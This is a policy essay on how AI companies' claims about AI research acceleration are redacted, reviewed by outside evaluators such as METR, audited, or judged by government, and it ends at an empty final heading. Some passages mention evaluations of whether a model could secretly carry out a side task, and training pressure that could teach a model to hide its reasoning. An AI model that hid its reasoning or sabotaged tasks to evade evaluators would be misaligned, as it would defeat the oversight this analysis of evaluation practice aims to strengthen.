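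The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reaches a similar position on policy grounds. It suggests setting thresholds for the riskiest automated research and, once a company exceeds one, giving it incentives to move staff and computing power to safer work. Such a rule needs evidence that the government can defend in public. IFP's first two recommendations are that companies publish information on trends in research automation and that Congress pass a transparency law. It argues that open letters and companies' private studies are not enough. As an example of the uncertainty, it notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested a faster trend starting with its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The unreleased models may explain the gap, but outsiders can't check that.

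Even advocates of publishing more don't publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Cotra worked on, explained its methods but left out the prompts and the code. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret the events about as well as she can.

### Making and judging a redacted summary

To make a redacted summary, a company writes a full report, removes the passages it wants to protect or replaces them with general descriptions, and publishes the rest. Readers then don't know how much is missing, why the company removed it, or whether it would have changed their minds. A reviewer who has read both versions can tell them. METR has used four criteria for this:

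- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the cuts are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the cuts bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The reviewer's published answer on the last point is a materiality statement. It tells readers whether the missing passages mattered.

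The clearest example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Anthropic's report argued that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a later catastrophe through its own actions. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages it removed from the public version.

METR reported that a footnote marked each of the five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR broadly accepted these labels but found two of them inexact. It said that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. Only someone who had read the hidden text could have made these small corrections.

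On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little harm. METR said the redacted information "did not have a large influence" on its conclusions, and it marked the places where private information had shaped its opinion. Readers who trust METR can therefore treat the five redactions as unimportant.

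However, the criteria apply only to passages that a company wrote and then removed. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not judge whether those answers belonged in the report. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its test of whether the model could secretly carry out a side task had methodological problems and the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Readers know this only because METR included it in its review. A company can also avoid redactions by leaving the evidence out of its report. This happened in a section on automated research that, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), relied substantially on non-public evidence but had no redactions for METR to assess.

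The materiality criterion is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only the reviewer's disagreements. Suppose one hidden table convinces a reviewer to accept a company's whole argument. With no disagreement, nothing material is missing under the literal wording, even though the public can't see the evidence that convinced the reviewer.

*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's first review of this kind, avoided this problem by naming redacted evidence that supported METR's agreement with the report. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ between generations. METR accepted that these details would plausibly benefit competitors, and thought that publishing them would do little or nothing for transparency or safety. But it had relied on two of the removed items. One was an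 estimate of how much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, had grown between models. The other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information. The final report disclosed that METR had seen the estimate and some details of the differences, and METR agreed that Anthropic should withhold the contents. So a redaction can be reasonable even when the withheld information is material. METR also noted that it could not directly verify the effective-compute estimates, so the public had to rely on METR, which was itself relying on Anthropic.

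One of the better arguments for publication comes from the same review. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If more people had access to the evidence, they would presumably ask more such questions.

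The two items that mattered in 2025 both concerned how much better new models were and why. This is supporting evidence in a report on sabotage but the main subject of a report on acceleration. That difference helps explain why METR described the cuts in March 2026 as minor but said in November that Anthropic had removed much of the most informative evidence. Redaction that works well for other risks may work badly for AI research automation.

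### How much a materiality statement is worth

Materiality statements can be very short. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked what had been redacted, and Lucas Sato of METR answered in an online comment. The redactions covered details of a checklist OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review the text because METR had not intended the evaluation as "a robust formal oversight artifact". By the same reasoning, a declaration that may change the law should meet a higher standard.

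A reviewer that doesn't contest a redaction may still disagree with it. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These compromises are normal in a negotiation, but they mean that readers see only the disputes the reviewer thought worth pursuing.

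The reviewer's own text may also be cut. In March 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review. It didn't, but METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

By October, Anthropic and METR had agreed to this for a new arrangement that placed METR staff inside Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic has no power to block what METR concludes about the company's risks, incidents or practices, though it may insist on redactions within narrow limits. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so in public as long as it keeps the hidden material secret. In the same week, METR proposed that all developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness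 about redactions and limits on access. The earlier criteria covered cuts to a company's report, and these proposals also protect the reviewer's own report.

The November assessment, which McCandlish described as separate from the new arrangement, did not use these terms. According to uncutnews.ch, Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. This one general reason covered cuts that mattered much more than the five minor ones in March, each of which had its own label.

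### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new one. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

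In METR's terms, the law covers scope and justification, but it does not require an outsider to read the full text, weigh the public's interest against the company's, or report whether the cuts were material. Because the duty to explain cuts is limited, a company can also be vaguest about the most sensitive ones.

The timing is a bigger problem for research automation. SB 53 ties the public report to a model's release, so a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only for its own research. The largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't receive them.

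New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" in a developer's published safety protocol, for reasons that included protecting trade secrets, public safety and privacy. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. New York later rewrote much of the act to bring it closer to California's.

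The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, distinguishes more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Signatories give the full model report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models, and may redact it only where national security law requires them to. They have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove "sensitive commercial information" from it. This gives the regulator better evidence than California's approach does, but it gives the public a weaker claim to see that evidence, because California requires companies to publish their document and to have a reason for anything they redact.

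### Whether publication would help rivals

The main objection to publishing more is McCandlish's argument that it would hand rivals a roadmap. The strength of this objection depends on what a rival could do with each published item.

| Item | What a rival learns | What the public can do with it | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single acceleration factor | That using AI in research seems to pay, and roughly how well | Compare the pace with a threshold | Weak |
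| A time series of model scores | When the pace changed, and how good unreleased models are | Recalculate the factor with other baselines | Weak for old scores, moderate for new ones |
| A list of bottlenecks | Which obstacles to work on and which to ignore | Judge whether the pace will keep rising | Moderate, and stronger if it includes measurements |
| A training method | How to obtain the gain | Very little without a laboratory's computing power | Strong |

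Anthropic has in effect accepted that the information in the first row can be published, since it put acceleration factors in its own system cards and let METR publish another. A rival that reads a factor of 1.9 learns that AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, but not how to get the same speedup. Anthropic's main competitors also already use AI heavily in their research.

A rival could learn more from a time series. Because METR has already dated the unreleased models, the rival could compare a jump in their scores with known hires or chip purchases, but could only guess roughly at the cause. The public would benefit much more. Anyone with the full series could look for the fast earlier period that Anthropic's policy uses as its baseline, instead of relying on METR's average. If the newest scores are too sensitive, a company could publish them six months late.

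Bottlenecks are harder to classify. Suppose a rival suspects four obstacles to faster progress and divides its efforts equally among them. If it learns that two don't matter, it can put twice as much effort into each of the others. This advantage supports McCandlish's argument. But METR has already published its finding of no significant bottleneck, and a rival who trusts METR can act on it. The most useful part of the answer is therefore already public, though the redaction may still protect valuable measurements.

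The objection is strongest for training methods. Publishing a method that makes models better at research would help any developer with enough chips, including one with poor safeguards, and few people outside such companies could test the method. Cotra accepts that the need to protect intellectual property makes complete transparency impossible. A company could still publish roughly how much of its progress came from new methods without describing them.

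Companies should sometimes publish information because it helps their rivals. Cotra writes that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. If one company finds a better way to monitor its agents, she wants the others to copy it. The chance of helping other developers is therefore a good reason to withhold a faster training method, but not a method for controlling models. Some information is useful for both building models and making them safe, however. A person familiar with the talks between companies and evaluators told Reuters, in the story NDTV carried, that crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

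The objection also weakens with time. If a company is making two years' normal progress in one, its training methods should go out of date about twice as quickly, so secrecy protects them for less time. California's five-year retention rule would preserve the hidden text, although the law sets no date for releasing it. Delayed publication would let outsiders check how honest a company had been and decide how far to trust its next declaration, but it would come too late to help a legislature that has to respond to the current one.

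### How a true summary can mislead

An accurate summary can mislead by omitting the most revealing estimates, or by giving final answers without the earlier ones they replaced. Anthropic's sabotage report relied mainly on a staff survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. It stated that none of the 16 participants believed the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. The model's system card added that three participants had at first thought this was likely and two had thought it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

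The "0 of 16" figure was accurate as a final count, but METR thought it somewhat overstated the result because the follow-up might have pressured people to change their minds. The initial count of 5 out of 16 would have given readers a very different impression. This error came to light because Anthropic had published the original answers elsewhere. If those answers had been confidential, only an inside reviewer could have pointed it out.

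Rounding is most misleading near a threshold. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

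Suppose an analyst's best estimate is 1.97, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 46%. "Not yet 2" accurately describes the best estimate, but most readers would take it to mean that the true figure was unlikely to exceed 2.

The public version of the August report also left out a caveat. Brinsa writes that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Omitting that remark makes an uncertain judgement look settled, much as the American government's public summary of its intelligence on Iraq did in 2002. The remark reveals no training method, so the argument about helping rivals can't justify leaving it out.

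A redacted summary can include the estimate, its range and the authors' doubts even when it can't include the evidence. A reviewer can also say whether the missing passages would raise or lower a reader's estimate, as METR did for the August report. In most cases, this wouldn't reveal anything a rival could copy.

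## The case for reviewers who see everything and vouch for the result

Only someone who has read both the full and redacted versions of a report can tell the public whether the missing passages would raise or lower an estimate. Some researchers would rely on such reviewers for an entire declaration. In their view, the public doesn't need to see the evidence if someone it has reason to trust has seen all of it and is free to say what it supports. Investors already accept this when they buy shares in a company whose accounts only its auditor has examined in detail.

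In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders can't judge from published information alone how far to trust an AI company, because many details that matter to safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to doubt companies that check their own work. They would have independent experts assess the evidence, whereas Cotra wants readers to be able to assess it themselves.

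### A survey of 16 employees

A February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, used private documents and correspondence to examine that survey.

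The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

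Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five people who had at first given higher answers never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. It said this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a no. The final count of none out of 16 was therefore wrong, because fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. The count still looked accurate to anyone who had only the published documents.

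METR also saw how Anthropic had presented the survey to its staff. The title mentioned "ASL 4", the safety level at stake, and the first line told respondents that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR did not object to telling people what the survey was for, but it thought this wording might encourage them to understate what the model could do. The risk report also omitted the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the result sound slightly more reassuring than it was.

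METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Some of Anthropic's private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, supported this conclusion, but METR did not find it sufficient. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

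This evidence existed because Opus 4.6 was publicly available. If a company makes the same argument about a model that only its own researchers use, a reviewer has no record of public use to consult, and an inadequate survey might be most of the evidence.

Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation. METR objected that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. By November, METR was mainly trying to measure that kind of acceleration.

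Anthropic saw METR's draft criticisms before publication and was expected to correct the miscounted answer and restore "modest". METR therefore wrote a second review of the report as it would read after the corrections, with those two criticisms removed. It published both versions and advised readers to go by the original (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's report would still have improved, but outsiders would not have known that it took a reviewer to find the error.

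METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic's method could not support it. A headline reporting only the agreement would have been true, but it would have left out the finding that matters most for the next declaration.

### What a reviewer's word is worth

METR could say all this because the terms of its review allowed it, but terms vary a good deal between reviews. The company usually chooses the reviewer, so it can pick one it expects to be gentle, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back knows this. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

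Payment creates a similar pressure. METR takes no money for risk assessments and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a company's fees to survive, though it does need the company's evidence. Anthropic's other main evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund Accenture's work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded reviewers shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

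A reviewer can vouch only for what it has seen. When METR reviewed the staff survey, it received summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, not the messages themselves. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees, but it couldn't check. Sometimes a reviewer also has to know what to ask for. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

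A non-disclosure agreement obliges the reviewer to keep the company's secrets, and publication review lets the company enforce this before a report appears. The company may only be able to redact particular passages, or it may be able to veto the whole report. A veto is worse for the public because people won't know that a review was blocked unless they knew it was under way. Anthropic held a veto in May, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have asked why if no report had appeared.

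The reviewer also needs the right to report that the company cut something and the right to disagree in public. By November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could also say whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. It used its right to disagree the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

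| Term | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | Anthropic's | Anthropic's |
| Payment to METR | None, though AI companies give it free usage | The same |
| Evidence | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, a private supplement, answers to questions | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews, the private August risk report |
| Anthropic's control of the text | Redaction, and a veto over the whole review | Redaction of any non-public information |
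| What METR could say about cuts | That Anthropic had made them | Also whether its findings depended on them |
| Cuts made | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative for its acceleration findings |
| Main disagreement | The evidence did not support the conclusion | The threshold may already have been crossed |

Anthropic had the greater formal power to make redactions in May, but it removed nothing. It had the same power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review in October based only on the company's internal report, and again it made no redactions. The heavy cuts came when METR saw the most. A rival could learn a great deal from records of what makes training faster, but little from a survey of 16 people. Better access therefore improves the reviewer's judgement, but it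 can also lead to more redactions, which leave the public more dependent on that judgement.

The unused veto may still have mattered, because reviewers can adjust a draft to avoid a fight, and a list of redactions would not reveal those adjustments. METR and Redwood admitted something like this about their Hugging Face report. According to Reuters, they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

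Still, in November, the same month Anthropic planned to sell shares, METR published a finding that the company might have crossed a threshold months earlier. Anthropic had good reason to dislike that finding, so its publication is better evidence of METR's freedom than any contract clause.

### Turning reviews into audits

Brundage and colleagues want a profession with common standards to replace the terms that each company negotiates privately. Under their definition of frontier AI auditing, outsiders with deep and secure access rigorously check the most advanced developers' claims about safety and security. Auditors would also compare the developers' practices with relevant standards and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Including those models matters for research automation because they do the research.

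The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2 they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

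Such a grade would be useful beside an acceleration factor. A figure of 1.9 is more credible if the auditor ran the tests itself than if it copied the scores from the company's spreadsheet, and readers can't tell which happened from the number alone. METR's November assessment went well beyond testing one model, but it relied on data that Anthropic supplied and fell far short of the level at which a reviewer could rule out deception.

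The proposal also covers how auditors are chosen and paid. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, would supervise the auditors. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or redacted version.

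Audit findings would expire when their assumptions stopped being true, since a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Expiry would especially suit findings about acceleration. METR's data stopped in late October, and a company moving at twice its old pace makes a normal year's progress in six months.

The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI companies and could gain work from the proposal. That is a reason to examine closely how whoever supervises the auditors would operate, though people who have done such reviews are also the most likely to know where they fail.

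An Illinois law, SB 315, requires audits, so a company can't avoid one by not inviting an auditor. The requirement's value for declarations on research automation depends on what the auditor has to check. An audit can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without testing whether its estimate of acceleration was right. For example, if the procedure requires managers to consider a staff survey, the company can pass even if the survey is bad.

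### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators a continuing place inside the company, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask about decisions as staff make them, instead of receiving documents afterwards.

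The two companies were slower to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported, citing two people who knew of the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. In late September, both companies had signed a White House accord that called for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

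Anthropic then gave up its veto in the October agreement with METR. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' permanent inspectors in large banks. That comparison is somewhat generous because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its inspectors to leave.

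METR still may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. The architecture details could matter for a finding on acceleration. If a new architecture caused part of a speed-up, METR could see that the models had improved faster without being able to confirm how much of the gain came from the new design and how much from AI doing the research.

Few evaluators have METR's terms. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. So the phrase "independently evaluated by an outside organisation" could describe a report whether or not Anthropic had the power to block it.

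OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day before it declared GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none tests that declaration. Zvi concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these are good partners doing useful work, but that short projects without access to the company's internal Slack fall well short of what Altman promised. None of the four organizations checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

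Under unusually detailed terms, Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to attest. This rule protects OpenAI against an employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that exposed the miscounted survey answer, which METR learned of from private correspondence with Anthropic.

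Interviews are useful only if staff dare to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, an evaluator who hears no complaints at OpenAI now has to consider that staff may be withholding them.

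### Special advocates and the JASON scientists

Courts and defence ministries have relied on trusted readers of secret evidence for much longer. In 1997, the British Parliament created a tribunal to hear immigration appeals that involve national security. The government can present secret evidence there in a closed hearing, without the appellant or the appellant's own lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance, represents the appellant's interests at the hearing. But once special advocates have read the secret evidence, they need the tribunal's permission to speak to the appellant, and the government can object.

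Suppose a secret file records that a man attended a meeting in Leeds on 4 March. He spent that day in hospital and could prove it, but nobody may tell him the date. His special advocate has seen all the evidence against him but can't find the mistake, because she doesn't know to look for a hospital record. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions.

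An inside reviewer of an AI company has a milder form of the same difficulty. METR can't show Anthropic's redacted analysis of bottlenecks to a chip engineer or an economist who might notice an error. The court's remedy suggests a partial answer. If a company publishes the outline of its argument early enough, outsiders can send the reviewer their objections, and the reviewer can test them against the hidden data. Someone who suspects that Anthropic was only catching up with its rivals could ask METR to check, and METR could report the answer without publishing the evidence.

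Special advocates also have a duty to argue for one side, which METR does not. A reviewer who aims for balance may settle on a comfortable reading of ambiguous records. A company could ask a second person with the same access to make the best case that the first reviewer is wrong.

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, comes closer to what AI companies need. Its members hold security clearances and can question the people who produced the secret evidence. In 1995 a JASON study team that included veteran weapon designers concluded that American nuclear weapons would remain safe and reliable if the country stopped testing them altogether, given a strong programme of maintenance and research. JASON published its summary and conclusions and kept the technical detail classified. That August President Clinton announced that the United States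 would seek a complete ban on test explosions.

JASON chooses its own members. In 2002 it refused to admit candidates put forward by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so DARPA stopped sponsoring it and another Pentagon office took over. When the Pentagon ended the contract in 2019, the agency that looks after the nuclear arsenal became its sponsor. JASON could refuse DARPA's candidates and still survive because more than one part of the government wanted its advice. METR has some of the same protection as long as several AI companies want its approval.

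### Goodwill, shared outlook and mistakes nobody catches

The main weakness of the current system is that companies can end it. Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again. Brundage and colleagues would make reviewers less dependent on companies' willingness by having insurers and government buyers offer incentives, and a law can go further by requiring companies to give reviewers access. Until then, a company can at least publicly commit to a reviewer and a date before anyone knows the result, so that the public can draw conclusions if the company cancels the review.

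Critics can also object that reviewers and companies think too much alike. Both come from a small field, and METR's donors fund it partly to track self-improving AI, so it may be more likely than others to see signs of it. METR's record is some evidence against this, since in May it agreed that the risk was very low even though it disliked the argument and could have withheld its agreement. But METR could have both a bias towards alarm and a fear of losing access, and the two wouldn't necessarily cancel out. Reviewers from outside the field, such as accountants or statisticians, could easily have spotted the problem with a survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%", but they would be less help in deciding whether a jump in a training curve came from better algorithms.

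The science of testing AI models limits even reviewers who see all the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research saying it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

A single reviewer can also be wrong, and if the evidence is secret, nobody else can find the error. Appointing a second reviewer can reduce this risk. In the illustration where a reviewer raised belief in a declaration to 87%, there were 240 true declarations and 35 false ones that the reviewer had missed. If a second reviewer of equal skill caught three quarters of those 35, about 9 would remain and belief would rise to 96%. If the second reviewer had the same training, read the same company summaries and made the same mistakes, all 35 would remain and belief would stay at 87%. A second reviewer therefore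 helps most when it collects its own data or comes from a different background.

Companies have a fair objection to adding reviewers, since secrets could leak from each one. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Reuters reported that the companies were considering a rule against evaluators working at two laboratories at once. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent the same person from comparing Anthropic's internal progress with OpenAI's, the comparison that could best show whether Anthropic was accelerating or catching up.

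Published disagreement between reviewers can help even when the public can't settle it. In 2009 JASON reported that existing methods could extend the lives of American nuclear warheads for decades. The directors of the three US weapons laboratories, who had access to the classified work, expressed reservations about that conclusion in letters that a congressman released the following year. Readers learned that qualified people with the same access disagreed, and could ask each side for its reasons.

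METR disclosed in November that its team had disagreed. Dissenting reviewers could add their own estimates and say whether they disagreed about the data or how to interpret them. If two of ten reviewers favoured a factor of 1.3 because they distrusted the index, publishing that would give readers more information than the majority's figure of 2 alone, and Anthropic's rivals would learn nothing about how to train a model.

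## The case for a classified government determination

Outside reviewers can examine a company only if it invites them, and companies may stop them from working at two laboratories at once. A government can compel a company to hand over records, and its security agencies already have secure buildings and staff with clearances. Supporters of a classified determination would let such an agency see all the evidence and decide whether a developer or model has crossed a capability threshold. The agency could announce its decision or act on it without making it public.

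An agency can stop companies from gaming its tests by keeping them secret. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and prevents a developer from training its model to score just below the threshold to avoid the duties that come with crossing it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticises the American system described below, but accepts that classifying tests of hacking ability stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

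An agency could also combine evidence that no private reviewer sees together. METR's November assessment used Anthropic's data, so it couldn't settle Zvi's suspicion that Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI. An agency with records from both companies could compare them, then add what its intelligence officers knew about laboratories abroad. It could also act without revealing a laboratory's methods to rivals. If it ordered tighter security at a laboratory whose models had begun to do most of the research, competitors might learn that something had happened there, but not how the laboratory had achieved it.

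### The text of Executive Order 14409

The United States already has a system of this kind for AI hacking capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set the system up.

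The order required a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, determines whether a model meets that threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, has a say in designing the process, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult about the determination.

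"Such a determination" could refer to the director choosing the threshold, judging a particular model, or both, because the preceding sentence covers assessing models and setting the threshold. Hickok and the law firm Wilson Sonsini both interpret it as the power to judge each model.

The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor warns that developers may therefore learn little about how the government evaluated their models. The order sets no deadline for a reply, and a developer that disagrees has few ways to contest a decision based on a classified record.

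Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The government has access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners, and that release may come well before the public launch.

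### Why the system would not transfer easily

Executive Order 14409 covers cyber capability, not AI research automation. A model that could replace most of OpenAI's researchers but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. Some parts of the system would still be useful for assessing research automation, but others would need replacing.

| Part of the system | For cyber capability | For AI research automation |
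|---|---|---|
| Secret tests | Hide what the government can detect and stop companies from training on the questions | Still stop training on the questions, but can't measure a developer's pace |
| Up to 30 days with a model | Allows time for many hacking tests | Shows little, since the evidence is in company records covering a year or more |
| Access shortly before release | Comes before most outsiders can misuse the model | May come months after the developer began using the model for research |
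| The NSA as judge | Has long experience of hacking | Would need experts in how AI companies do research |
| Voluntary participation | Misses developers that decline | Also misses them, and fewer outsiders would notice |

The reported details fit research automation even less well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that officials encouraged companies in August to submit models as close as possible to public release, but the models that matter most for research automation may never be released publicly. Axios also reports that the framework would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. If a company uses the model in its own research, this would interrupt the work that the government wanted to measure.

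To judge research automation, a government would do better to start with its power to demand information. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the president can require companies to report on commercial capabilities that matter to national security, and that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to get such information from AI developers. With regular figures on computing power, staff, internal test scores and the work done by AI, an agency could calculate an acceleration factor for each company. The agency would also need to ask researchers where the important ideas came from.

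### What happened after June

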